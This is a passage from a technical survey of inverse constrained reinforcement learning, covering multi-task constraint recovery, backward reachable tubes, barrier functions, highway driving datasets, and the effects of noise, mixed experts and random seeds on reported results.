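1. Keep only the cost functions under which every expert's expected total cost is at most zero. (Costs run from −1 to 1 here, so a policy can meet a budget of zero.)
2. For each task, train a policy under the current cost with a budget of zero.
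3. Choose the cost that best separates all the policies so far from the experts, averaged over tasks, with a regulariser to keep it from changing too abruptly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and return the cost function that does best on validation data.

The hall example shows what extra tasks contribute. If an expert visits $(0,-16)$, $w$ must be below 0.75 for that point to score above 0.5. This allows some safe states, but with $w=0.7$ the forbidden point $(-5,16)$ still scores 0.96. Lowering that score takes a task whose reward draws the learner to the point while the expert stays away. A good set of tasks therefore needs experts that cover the safe states and rewards that draw the learner to the forbidden ones.

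Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ant in a maze with walls it could walk through at a cost of 1 per step. They used ten tasks with different goals in the rightmost column and drew each learned constraint as a 10-by-10 map. Every map included all 36 cells that were really wall, but most also included cells that were not.

| Constraint | Open cells wrongly marked as wall |
|---|---|
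| One task | 15 |
| Average of ten single-task networks | 16 |
| Maximum of ten single-task networks | 33 |
| One network trained on all ten tasks | 0 |

The single-task network blocked seven of the ten goal cells. Combining ten such networks did not help, because each forbids routes that only the other experts used. Kim and colleagues did not try taking the minimum across the networks, which would forbid a cell only if all ten did.

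The result is strong evidence that coverage matters, but the policies were tested on the same ten tasks that supplied the demonstrations. For new tasks, Kim and colleagues prove that the learned policies are on average nearly as safe and as rewarding as the experts if there are enough training tasks from the same source. With 1,000 candidate constraints, 95% confidence and an error of a tenth of the scale in their bound, their formula requires about 530 training tasks. Ten were enough in the maze, probably because the experts' routes covered most of the open cells.

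In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, Jang, Song and Park (2023) approach transfer differently, by splitting a learned reward into a part for the task and a remainder that acts as a soft constraint. They report success rates in new scenarios up to 72% higher than the next best method's.

### States from which failure is unavoidable

Even with perfect coverage, the learned constraint may not be the rule the expert had in mind. For example, a car driving straight at a wall fails when it hits the wall, but at speed $v$ with maximum deceleration $b$ it needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop.

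| Speed | Stopping distance, strong brakes (8 m/s²) | Stopping distance, weak brakes (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | 12.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.25 m | 112.5 m |

A car doing 20 m/s at 20 metres from the wall has not hit anything yet, but it will, even with strong brakes. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) makes the same distinction between satisfying a constraint now and being safe. The backward reachable tube is the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, including the failure states themselves.

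No safe demonstration can enter this set. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that an expert told to avoid only the wall and an expert told to avoid the whole set have the same best policies, so demonstrations cannot tell the two rules apart. They then show which one the learner recovers. In the first round there is no constraint, and the entropy bonus takes the learner everywhere. The best classifier gives each state the cost

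$$\hat c(s) = \log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where $\rho$ is how often each visits the state. The cost is infinite exactly where the expert never goes. If the expert visits every state from which it can stay safe, this is the backward reachable tube.

That condition is demanding because a real expert leaves many safe states unvisited, and the formula gives those an infinite cost too. Demonstrations from several tasks help because together they cover more states. The proof also treats failure as certain inside the tube, but under the formal definition it is certain only with the worst possible disturbances. With milder disturbances, an expert may pass through some of these states without failing.

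Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that steers around a circular obstacle, using the method of Kim and colleagues and about 200 demonstrations for each of two versions of the car. The learned constraints resembled the tubes that Qadri and colleagues had computed from the equations of motion, and the less agile car had the larger tube. They attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations. Covering more tasks would have taken a lot of computation, since each task needs its own policy training. For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle, which may explain why earlier tests on agile robots did not show a difference between the two.

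The learned constraint therefore depends on the robot that supplied the demonstrations. If they come from a car with weak brakes, a car with strong brakes must stay 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, when 25 metres would be enough. If they come from the car with strong brakes, the constraint forbids no state that is safe for the car with weak brakes, but it allows some from which that car will crash, such as 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. A policy trained in a simulator can learn to brake earlier, but a check of the current state alone would detect the violation too late for the car to stop.

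A constraint learned from a moderately agile robot appears not to make a less agile one too cautious, although Qadri and colleagues say it does. A car with weak brakes that stops just in time is always twice as far from the wall as a car with strong brakes would need to be at the same speed, so it never enters the stronger car's forbidden set. The same reasoning holds whenever the demonstrator's tube lies inside the other robot's. An agile demonstrator is therefore the better choice if several robots will use the constraint. Qadri and colleagues also suggest learning a constraint from each of several robots and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids, but they have not tested this.

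### Training control barrier functions

For a safety filter on the same robot, the dependence on dynamics is an advantage. A control barrier function $B(x)$ is at least zero on a set of safe states, and in each of them some control $u$ must satisfy

$$\dot B(x,u) + \alpha\big(B(x)\big) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. At the edge of the set, $B$ is zero and so cannot fall any further, which keeps the system inside. A state from which a crash is unavoidable cannot belong to such a set, so training a barrier function needs labels that exclude the whole backward reachable tube. A well-trained learned constraint supplies them.

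*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses the learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then trains the barrier function on those labels. ROCBF, an earlier method, treats the states at the edge of the demonstrations as unsafe. The table gives the collision rate followed by the rate of reaching the goal.

| System | Learned labels | True labels | ROCBF |
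|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D robot | 0% / 81% | 0% / 86% | 0% / 10% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% | 5% / 95% |
| Car | 1.8% / 98% | 0.3% / 99.6% | 69% / 6% |
| Quadrotor | 17% / 77% | 1.5% / 98% | 75% / 0% |

Learned labels come close to true ones on three systems but not on the quadrotor. Part of the quadrotor's gap comes from a shortcut used in training, which is to search a coarse grid of controls. Without the shortcut, its collision rate fell to 9%. Results also depend heavily on the cost threshold for counting a state as unsafe, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the four systems.

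### Checking a constraint before reusing it

The easiest check is to list the range of each input in the expert's and the policies' data. If an input never changes, like $y$ in the corridor, the network's response to it may be arbitrary. Ranges miss unusual combinations, such as high speed close to a wall. A density model can find these, such as the flow that Gaurav and colleagues use to reweight trajectories. A simpler option is to train a small classifier to distinguish new data from the training data, as Kang and colleagues do. Their score is the average probability that the classifier assigns to new data being new, which is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if it separates them perfectly. These checks show where the network is extrapolating, but not whether its output there is wrong.

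Plots can show the direction of an error. One can vary two inputs well beyond the data, hold the others at realistic values, and plot the score with the visited states on top. Repeating this for networks trained with different random seeds shows which parts of the boundary the data determine. In the hall example, the networks would all put the wall in the same place at $y=0$ but slant it differently.

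A stronger test is to freeze the constraint and train new policies from scratch, including some with new starting points and rewards. Testing only the original policy is not enough. When McKinney and colleagues gave the original half-cheetah policies more training during reward learning, those policies improved but new ones got worse, probably because the better policies produced data from a narrower range of behaviour. Averaging five reward networks solved the problem in the two-room world, and the same may work for constraints.

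The new policies should also train for longer than the original ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained policies on corrected rewards in three environments, with nearly optimal results. In the blood-sugar control simulation, however, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the correction. If a new policy breaks the true constraint, the learned constraint allows something it should forbid. If the policy is safe but earns less reward than one that ignores the constraint, as in the 2021 test, the learned constraint is probably too strict or its budget impossible to meet.

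When these checks find a doubtful region, the best remedy is a demonstration there, and *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* automates the choice of its start and goal. In the hall, an expert that passes close to the wall at $(-2.9,-16)$ would force $w$ below 0.025, which would reopen the safe ground and close the gap at $y=16$. A larger network can learn a curved boundary, so it would need demonstrations on both sides of the corridor.

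## Inferring speed, distance and lane constraints from highway data

Highway recordings show thousands of drivers keeping to limits that are hard to write down, which seems to make them ideal for ICRL. The best-known highway test, however, takes its demonstrations from trained agents and uses the recorded vehicles only as surrounding traffic. Other studies learn from the human drivers themselves, whose true constraints are unknown.

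### What the drones recorded

*The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) presents traffic recordings from a drone that hovered beside German highways near Cologne and filmed about 420 metres of road at a time. The 60 recordings, made at six sites, total 16.5 hours and contain 110,000 vehicles, which drove 45,000 km in total. Software located each vehicle 25 times a second, with an average error below 3 cm along and across the road. Drivers hardly notice the drone, so they should behave as usual.

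The recordings have gaps that matter for learning constraints. The drone flew only by day in sunny, windless weather, so the data can't show how drivers change their speed or distance in rain or darkness. Half of the vehicles are in view for less than 13.6 seconds. Krajewski and colleagues also found dangerous manoeuvres, mostly tailgating and risky lane changes, so the drivers don't all respect the same limits.

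A related dataset, exiD, covers places where drivers have to merge. According to *exiD (LevelX)*, a documentation page for the traffic replay software Tactics2D, the dataset has more than 16 hours of data in 92 recordings from seven highway entries and exits. Four of the sites have no speed limit, two have a limit of 100 km/h and one has a limit of 120 km/h.

### Turning recordings into a driving task

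For their benchmark, Liu and colleagues cut highD into 3,041 scenarios of fewer than 1,000 time steps each. At the start of an episode, the environment selects a scenario and puts the agent in control of one of its cars. The agent must reach a destination in time without leaving the road or hitting anything. It receives 76 numbers at each step, such as its speed and the distances to nearby vehicles, and returns two numbers that control the car. The code that collects these inputs comes from CommonRoad-RL, a toolkit for training driving agents.

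The other cars replay their recorded paths, so they don't react to the agent. Suppose a recorded car follows 20 metres behind at 30 m/s, and the agent slows to 25 m/s. A human driver would brake, but the replayed car keeps closing at 5 m/s and hits the agent four seconds later. The agent has to learn to avoid collisions that real drivers would help to prevent. It also can't learn that cutting in forces others to brake, because the replayed cars never brake in response. Liu and colleagues call the environment stochastic because drivers differ and each episode picks a scenario at random, but the traffic within a scenario is fixed.

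### The limits and where they come from

One task limits the agent's speed to 40 m/s (144 km/h), and the other requires a gap of at least 20 metres to other cars. Liu and colleagues chose both limits. As in the robot tasks, the demonstrations come from agents trained to obey these limits, so a method that does well has recovered an artificial rule rather than a limit that human drivers respect.

The distance rule is also far looser than the usual advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front.

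| Speed | Time gap at 20 m | Distance needed for two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 1.0 s | 40 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 0.67 s | 60 m |
| 40 m/s (144 km/h) | 0.5 s | 80 m |

Liu and colleagues tried more realistic rules and rejected them. With a minimum gap of 40 or 60 metres, even an agent that knew the rule drove badly, because it often left the road to keep its distance. With a speed limit of 30 or 35 m/s, many scenarios counted as violations whatever the agent did, because its car takes its initial speed from the recording and was already over the limit at the start.

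### Scores on the two tasks

Each entry gives the violation rate followed by the feasible reward, from training runs with three random seeds.

| Method | Speed limit | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| GACL | 14% / −19.3 | 19% / −17.0 |
| BC2L | 33% / −0.3 | 33% / 3.8 |
| MECL | 31% / 1.0 | 41% / 2.2 |
| VICRL | 24% / −0.9 | 31% / 4.6 |

GACL had the fewest violations on both tasks, but it drove badly. Its car left the road much more often than the other methods' cars did, and a car that leaves the road early has little time to speed or follow too closely.

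Among the methods that could drive, VICRL had the lowest violation rates and MECL the highest on the distance task. The difference between 31% and 41% is smaller than either method's standard deviation (15 and 17 percentage points). The rewards are even harder to separate, with standard deviations of around 11 for all three methods. The safest conclusion is that none of them learned to follow either rule reliably. They also failed to prevent collisions, especially on the distance task.

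In another test, the demonstrating agent obeyed both limits. The learners' violation rates stayed about the same as with one limit, but their rewards fell considerably. A driver who must obey both limits has fewer ways to earn reward, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the methods inferred the rules less well.

### Following distances learned from human drivers

In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav and colleagues used about 100 recorded human drives from a single highD scenario. They built an environment in which the agent controls only its acceleration and has to travel from one end of the road to the other without a collision. The constraint network takes the car's speed and its distance to the vehicle in front as inputs, so its output can be plotted on a two-dimensional map.

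They compared their soft-constraint method with the 2021 algorithm and an adversarial method. All three learned a minimum distance that grows with speed, whereas the benchmark fixes it at 20 metres. At 20 m/s, the learned minimum was roughly 60 to 80 metres for all three, or three to four seconds of travel. At 40 m/s, it was 125 to 150 metres for the soft-constraint method and 160 to 180 metres for the other two.

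The soft-constraint map looks the most plausible. The other two methods also gave a high cost to some very large gaps to the next car, which should be safe, and marked more of the human drivers' own states as costly.

But the drivers were probably not keeping to a minimum gap of three to four seconds. That is much longer than the recommended two seconds, and highD as a whole includes tailgating. Measuring between the cars' centres explains only a little of the difference. If both cars are 5 metres long, a distance of 60 metres between centres leaves 55 metres of clear road, which is still 2.75 seconds at 20 m/s.

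More likely, many drivers in light traffic have a long gap ahead without trying to keep one. If the reward favours reaching the end of the road sooner, the method can then infer a required distance when drivers simply prefer to travel at 110 km/h. A hundred drives from one scenario provide little variety to correct this error.

### Lane changes at entries and exits

For exiD, Gaurav and colleagues selected about 1,000 human drives from five scenarios. Each contains a single lane change with no other vehicles nearby. The state is the signed distance $d$ to the centre of the target lane, and the action is the sideways velocity $v$.

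The soft-constraint method gave a high cost to combinations where $d$ and $v$ have the same sign, which means the car is moving away from its target. At $d=10$ metres, it allowed only movement towards the lane, with $v$ at or below −1 m/s. At 2.5 metres, it allowed movement in either direction. The adversarial method produced a blurred map that forbade some of the drivers' behaviour, and the 2021 algorithm found no sensible constraint.

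This is a useful check that the method works on human data, but it reveals little about driving. A car that has to reach a lane must move towards it, so the learned rule mostly restates the task. The interesting limits on a lane change concern other traffic, such as the gap a driver needs before merging, but the selected drives contain no other traffic.

The soft-constraint method took 2 hours 22 minutes on this task, compared with 32 hours 20 minutes for the 2021 algorithm. On highD, the soft-constraint method was slower, taking 5 hours 9 minutes compared with 3 hours 34 minutes.

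### Staying in lane

*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a follow-up to the 2024 paper by Hugessen and colleagues, applies that paper's learned penalty to small robot cars in Duckietown, a model town for driving research. The reward is for speed, and the unknown constraint is to stay in the right-hand lane. The penalty network uses the leaky ReLU and L2 regularization, and the method does not use separate critics or resets.

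The demonstrations come from a controller, not from people. The controller picks a point on the centre line a fixed distance ahead and steers along the circular arc that leads there from the car's current heading. It uses the exact positions of the car and the lanes, which the simulator supplies.

The experiment compared four ways of training a policy, with three seeds each and 4 million simulator steps:

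- A policy trained only for speed drove well but spent much of its time outside the lane.
- A policy trained on a reward that people had designed by hand stayed in the lane but hardly moved.
- A policy trained by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, without the known reward for speed, also made little progress.
- The ICRL policy drove about as well as the speed-only policy and stayed in the lane for longer. On the larger of two circuits, it nearly doubled the time in lane.

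The result shows the benefit of knowing part of the reward. That part already gave the agent a reason to move, so ICRL only had to learn the lane rule from the demonstrations. The ICRL policy still left its lane more than the two slow policies did.

The best of the three trained policies then drove a real robot around a similar circuit. It completed a few laps without any adaptation to the differences between the simulator and the real world. This is encouraging, but there are no measurements of how often the real robot left its lane.

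### Constraints for a motion planner

A self-driving car usually has a motion planner, a program that generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and picks one. The planner can discard paths that a constraint forbids, so the constraint is useful even without a new policy. Using the planner within ICRL also avoids the slow policy training, because generating and comparing paths takes far less computation.

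Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021), in *How To Not Drive*, used this idea to learn from human drivers on a highway in Los Angeles. Their method needs a way to tell whether a situation resembles human driving. For this they use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, with larger errors on unfamiliar inputs. The input is a set of small images showing the positions and speeds of the cars. Training works as follows:

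1. Train the autoencoder on the human drives.
2. For each recorded situation, generate 91 paths by combining 7 sideways positions with 13 speeds.
3. Discard the paths that the current constraint network forbids, then pick the best of the rest, favouring a smooth ride close to the speed limit.
4. Label the human driver's steps as allowed. Label steps on the planner's path as forbidden only if the autoencoder finds them unlike human driving.
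5. Update the constraint network and return to step 2.

Step 4 leaves the planner's human-like steps unlabelled, which avoids the conflicting updates of the 2021 algorithm.

With the final constraint, 0.5% of the chosen paths led to a collision and 0.3% left the road. In 1.6% of situations, the constraint ruled out every path, which Rezaee and Yadmellat take as a sign that it is too strict.

The low collision rate is limited evidence of safe driving, because the planner chose one path per situation and never had to deal with the consequences of an earlier choice. The other cars again followed their recorded paths. Rezaee and Yadmellat defend this by arguing that a well-trained planner drives much like the recorded human, so the other cars would behave as they did in the recording. That is reasonable at the end of training, but early in training the planner's paths can differ greatly from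 the human's.

The data come from NGSIM, a collection filmed from tall buildings in 2005 and 2006. Krajewski and colleagues point out that its raw tracks include impossible speeds and collisions that never happened. If such errors remain in the data, step 4 labels an apparent collision as allowed.

### Learning without a simulator

*Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories* (Saeidi Mobarakeh, Khamidehi and colleagues, 2024) builds the constraint into the planner. It represents lanes and vehicle tracks as connected line segments instead of images. One network summarises how these lines relate to each other in a scene embedding, which the planner uses to propose $N$ paths that a real car could follow.

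Each path gets two scores. For path number $k$, the reward $r_k$ measures how closely it resembles human driving, and the constraint value $c_k$ runs from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed), like the feasibility score. The probability of choosing this path is

$$P_k = \frac{c_k\,e^{r_k}}{c_1 e^{r_1} + c_2 e^{r_2} + \dots + c_N e^{r_N}} .$$

This is the 2021 model applied to a short list of paths. The sum has only $N$ terms, so the method can compute it exactly without a simulator. For example, the planner might propose three paths, and the one most like human driving would cause a collision.

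| Path | $r$ | $c$ | Probability from $r$ alone | Probability from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake into a closing gap | 2.0 | 0.05 | 57% | 7% |
| Follow the car ahead | 1.5 | 0.95 | 35% | 77% |
| Slow down | 0.0 | 0.90 | 8% | 16% |

To train $c$, the method labels the path closest to the human driver's as 1. It labels a path as 0 if it leads to a collision, leaves the map or keeps the car stuck. The car counts as stuck only if it has already been stationary for a set time and another path would let it move safely, so waiting in a traffic jam isn't penalised. All other paths stay unlabelled.

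The next table shows the planner's results when driving continuously, averaged over five seeds. One dataset covers junctions without traffic lights, and the other congested highways.

| Data | Constraint labels | Reached goal without collision | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions | None | 60.3% | 29.6% | 0.4% |
| Junctions | Collisions | 67.0% | 22.9% | 0.2% |
| Junctions | All three | 69.2% | 24.6% | 0.0% |
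| Highways | None | 61.7% | 36.9% | 0.3% |
| Highways | Collisions | 68.6% | 30.5% | 0.1% |
| Highways | All three | 67.8% | 27.1% | 0.0% |

Adding constraints helped on both datasets, but the planner still collided in about a quarter of the scenarios. These rates cannot be compared with the 0.5% in *How To Not Drive*, which is for single short paths rather than whole drives.

The method also infers less than its name suggests, because its examples of forbidden behaviour come from three rules that people wrote in advance. The network learns to predict when a path will break one of these rules, but it cannot discover an unwritten rule, such as leaving more room behind a lorry. The 2021 method is closer to ICRL in this respect because it labels a path as forbidden when human drivers avoid it. Saeidi Mobarakeh and colleagues compared their planner only with its unconstrained version, arguing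 that existing constraint-learning methods need an accurate simulator.

*DRIVE* (2025), like earlier work, combines learned constraints with planning. It learns soft constraints from expert demonstrations and passes them to a planner that uses convex optimisation, a class of problems for which a computer can reliably find the best solution. The planner chooses a path based on both the constraints and goals such as efficiency and comfort.

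### Checking a limit when nobody knows the answer

Gaurav and colleagues could not calculate a constraint error on highD or exiD, so they judged whether their maps looked sensible, though the datasets would support stricter checks.

Posted speed limits offer a partial check on the learned constraints. A researcher could run the same method separately on each exiD site without using the posted limit as input. The learned limit should be lower at the 100 km/h sites than at the 120 km/h site. Many drivers exceed posted limits, so the order of the learned limits is a fairer test than their exact values. The four unrestricted sites are just as useful, because a method that finds a sharp speed limit there has probably mistaken the drivers' preferred speed for a rule.

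Following distances have no such key, but highD records fast cars catching up with slow ones. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the gap shrinks by 68 metres in 13.6 seconds, so many recordings should capture most of an approach. If drivers routinely close to 40 metres before they slow down, a learned minimum of 70 metres is not their limit. The dataset marks which vehicles are following another and which are driving freely, so it is easy to leave out drivers who happen to have an empty road ahead.

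Researchers can also impose a known limit on human data, for example by deleting every driver who exceeds 33 m/s, and check whether the method places the boundary there. However, the remaining drivers were not constrained by this limit, and most would not drive right up to it. A method could therefore miss the artificial limit and still detect a real one.

A more general check uses recordings from a site absent from the training data. For each recorded situation, a planner would choose one path with the learned constraint and one without it, and the researcher would measure which is closer to the human driver's path. A constraint that allows everything would bring no improvement, and one that forbids too much would often leave no path. This check works best for paths close to the recorded one, because the recording does not show how surrounding drivers would have responded to a very different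 path. Testing such a path takes simulated traffic that reacts or a real test track.

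## How far results hold when data, seeds or code change

The maximum entropy method matched the expert on the half-cheetah in the 2021 experiments, but a version of it (MECL) crossed the wall in 40% of episodes on a very similar task in the 2023 benchmark. Anyone relying on a published figure, or on their own result, needs to know how much it changes when the demonstrations, simulator, random seed or code changes.

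### Demonstrations that break the rule

Liu and colleagues inserted random actions while recording demonstrations, producing half-cheetah datasets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contain a violation. MECL handled these violations best, though it did much worse at 80% than at the lower rates. The adversarial method (GACL) and the plain classifier (BC2L) were affected most.

These percentages count trajectories, so they may overstate how much of the data is bad. If 80% of trajectories each contain 10 violating steps out of 1,000, only 0.8% of the expert's steps are behind the wall. An early policy that runs backward spends most of its steps there, so the constraint update still lowers the scores strongly. The bad data begin to matter once the policy has nearly stopped crossing the wall, because the expert then visits the forbidden side as often as the policy does.

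Hugessen and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 on the same half-cheetah datasets, comparing their learned-penalty method with MECL and GACL. GACL again failed, earning no feasible reward at any level. The learned penalty earned more than MECL at all three levels, although only the difference at 20% was statistically significant, and both methods had violation rates near zero. MECL's advantage in 2023 therefore does not show that a method needs a Lagrange multiplier to tolerate bad demonstrations. The retest also doesn't show what makes a method tolerant, because it covers only one robot and the two methods used different policy algorithms.

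Both tests used random actions to produce accidental violations, which are a poor imitation of deliberate ones. A driver who speeds whenever the road is empty, for example, gains from breaking the limit. A learner would treat such a driver as an expert who obeys a looser rule.

### Experts who follow different rules

A dataset can also be misleading when experts obey different rules. Suppose lorry drivers keep at least 50 metres from the vehicle ahead and car drivers keep at least 20. A hard constraint that fits the pooled data must allow everything any driver did, so the learner infers 20 metres for everyone. That is unsafe for lorries, and the error can't be detected from how well the constraint fits the data.

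*Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) infers a separate constraint for each type of expert from unlabelled demonstrations. Its method, MMICRL, repeatedly sorts the trajectories by type, updates each type's constraint with the 2021 gradient, and trains a policy for each type under that constraint. Each policy gets a bonus for steps that are typical of its own type and unlike those of the other types.

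For the sorting, a normalising flow estimates how likely each state-action pair is for each type $z$. If all types are equally common at first, the probability that trajectory $\tau$ came from type $z$ is

$$p(z\mid\tau)=\frac{\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau}p(s,a\mid z)}{\sum_{z'}\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau}p(s,a\mid z')} .$$

Using whole trajectories helps because a single step gives little information. If each step is 1.1 times as likely for a lorry as for a car, one step gives a 52% probability of a lorry and 50 such steps give 99%, though the 99% is too high because successive steps are not independent. Qiao and colleagues report more accurate constraints and better control than their baselines on grid worlds and simulated robots.

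The sorting requires that the types behave differently, and MMICRL attributes the difference to their constraints. By contrast, the 2026 method of Shah and colleagues assumes that all experts share one set of constraints and differ only in their preferences. If a driver stays 50 metres back, MMICRL would infer a stricter rule, while Shah and colleagues' method would infer a preference for caution. The trajectories alone may not show which is right, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the experts.

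On a 5-by-5 grid, Shah and colleagues report a mean squared constraint error of 0.027 for their method and 0.36 for the 2021 algorithm. Modelling two types of expert explains little of that gap. In a separate test on 50 mixed datasets, their method's error was 0.023 when it allowed for two types and 0.027 when it allowed for one, and the spread between datasets was larger than either figure. Most of the improvement probably comes from searching a small grid cell by cell, considering only unvisited cells, instead of training a network. The user must also choose the number of expert types in advance.

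### Rules that depend on what happened earlier

The constraint networks in most of the methods so far score one state and action at a time. They cannot express a rule such as "stay out of the blue area until you have reached the green one", because they give a position in the blue area the same score before and after the green area is reached.

*ILCL* presents a method for learning such rules and compares it with three one-step methods: the 2021 algorithm, Kim and colleagues' multi-task method, and Jang and colleagues' reward decomposition. A genetic algorithm searches for a logical formula that every demonstration satisfies and earlier policies violate. A new policy then trains under that formula, with an extra input that records how much of the formula the policy has satisfied so far.

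The tests cover two navigation rules, a wiping task and inserting a peg into a shallow hole, with five to ten seeds per task. In the training environments, *ILCL* had the lowest violation rate on every task, at most 32.5%. In new environments, all the one-step methods broke the true rule in more than 85% of episodes. On one navigation task, the learned formula was nearly right, with distance thresholds of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081 against true values of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.08.

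These results are little guide to how the one-step methods perform on one-step rules. All methods received the inputs that the true rule refers to, but the one-step methods had no record of the past. They could have expressed the navigation rule if given an input that switches from 0 to 1 when the robot reaches the green area, but the comparison doesn't include this setup. Someone who suspects that a rule depends on past events can try such an input first, if they can guess which events matter.

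*ILCL* itself broke the true rule in 63% of episodes on the peg task in new environments. Part of the cause is policy training, where the Lagrange multiplier softens the constraint. In a separate check, the researchers kept only trajectories that satisfied an example of the learned formula, and 11% of those on the peg task broke the true rule. This check separates errors in the constraint from errors in the policy, and it would work for any method.

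### Noise in the dynamics

Liu and colleagues tested sensitivity to the simulator by adding Gaussian noise to every transition, with standard deviations of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The methods generally held up until the noise reached about 0.1. Consistent with this, Xu and Liu later found that at 0.1, VICRL, the variational method, broke the constraint in 57% of their half-cheetah episodes, compared with none in the benchmark's noise-free test.

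MECL and BC2L had lower violation rates with moderate noise than with none. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise leading to stricter constraints. If so, the lower rates are not necessarily an improvement, because the constraints in their grid worlds were already too strict. Noise may instead push the policy into states it would otherwise miss, which gives the network more evidence. Gaurav and colleagues offered that explanation for their slippery grid, where the constraint error fell. Measuring the constraint error on the robots too would show which explanation is right.

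The same noise level can also have very different effects on different tasks. In Biased Pendulum, the best strip for the cart is 0.005 units wide, so noise of 0.01 in its position could move the cart out of the strip in one step. On the half-cheetah, where the wall is 3 units from the start, noise of 0.1 is small in any one step, but if it affects position and nothing corrects it, it adds up to a typical drift of 3.2 units over 1,000 steps. A noise test is easier to interpret if it includes a policy trained with the true constraint, which shows how many violations were unavoidable.

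### What five seeds can show

A random seed sets a network's starting weights and the random choices made during training, and it can affect results greatly. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tests imitation methods on a low-cost robot arm. One method, trained with four seeds on the same 50 demonstrations, succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 attempts. With 200 demonstrations, it succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7. The average fell from 5.25 to 3.75, but eight results that vary this much are too few to conclude that extra demonstrations do harm.

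Costs can vary even more than rewards when a training run is repeated. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) repeated five training runs on one task. Rewards differed by up to 47% within a pair. In four of the five pairs, one run's cost was more than double the other's at some point in training.

The interquartile mean summarises such scores by averaging only the middle half of the runs, so one extreme run cannot dominate. A bootstrap interval shows how uncertain a summary is. To compute one for five seeds, a program draws five results at random from the original five, allowing repeats, and recalculates the summary. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the recalculated values.

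Suppose five seeds of a method have violation rates of 0%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 88%. With five runs, common software drops the lowest and highest rates, here 0% and 88%.

| Summary | Value | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20% | 2% to 54% |
| Interquartile mean | 4% | 1% to 61% |

The interquartile mean makes the method look safe because it leaves out the run that failed, and only the interval indicates a problem. Leaving out that run is reasonable when measuring rewards but risky when measuring violations, where it may be the most important result.

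The interquartile mean can hide more violations when tasks are pooled. Five tasks with five seeds each give 25 runs, and the interquartile mean drops the six lowest and six highest. A method that always crosses the wall on one task and never on the other four would score 0%, although its mean is 20%. Hugessen and colleagues also report other summaries and the results for each task, which would reveal such a failure. Their bootstrap intervals follow a procedure by Agarwal and colleagues.

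No summary statistic can reveal failures that did not occur in the seeds tested. If 30% of a method's training runs produce a policy that breaks the constraint in every episode, and the rest produce policies that never break it, a five-seed study would report no violations 17% of the time and a violation rate of at least 60% about 16% of the time. If two groups each tested this method with five seeds, their results would differ by 40 percentage points or more in 30% of cases, and a reader could easily mistake that gap for a real difference between two methods.

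The benchmark's violation rates of 0% for VICRL and GACL on the half-cheetah come from five seeds each. If none of the five runs has a violation, the bootstrap interval is 0% to 0%, because every resample contains only zeros. But five such runs only rule out, with 95% confidence, that the share of runs with violations is above 45%. Ruling out a share above 5% takes 59 runs without a violation.

Liu and colleagues report MECL's 40% with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, so it is also uncertain. If that is the spread between the five seeds, a conventional 95% interval for the mean runs from about 10% to 70%. More test episodes would not narrow this interval much, since they would only measure the same five policies more precisely.

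Other kinds of reinforcement learning have the same problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that Henderson and colleagues trained leading algorithms on simulated robots, kept the settings fixed, and got learning curves from different seeds that did not overlap. The survey also reports that Agarwal and colleagues, using a suite of video games, found that a useless change looks beneficial more than half the time when researchers compare average scores from five runs without any measure of uncertainty. This is roughly what one should expect, because one of two equal methods nearly always scores higher by chance.

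### A seed does not fix the result

Rerunning an experiment with the same seed may not reproduce its result. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) discloses that its program accepted a seed but never passed it to the random number generators that mattered. The three runs per setting are still valid independent samples, but nobody can recreate any of them. The list of software libraries also left out the version numbers.

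Hardware can also change results. The experiments in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran twice with identical code and seeds on a cluster with several kinds of processor. Of 832 runs, 443 gave different results the second time. One of them always produced 1.60 collisions on one kind of processor and 2.00 on another. Averaging over eight seeds removed most of the effect, leaving differences of only about 4%. Tiny rounding differences can grow over a long training run, and constraint updates that depend on the policy's own data can amplify them further.

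### The same method in different code

The conflicting half-cheetah results are a good test of how to compare implementations. The table shows the two original experiments and the SAC-based version that Hugessen and colleagues tried to build.

| | Anwar and colleagues (2021) | Liu and colleagues (MECL) | Hugessen and colleagues (SAC version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | About as good as the expert | 40% violations, reward 3,020 | No setting worked well on all five tasks |
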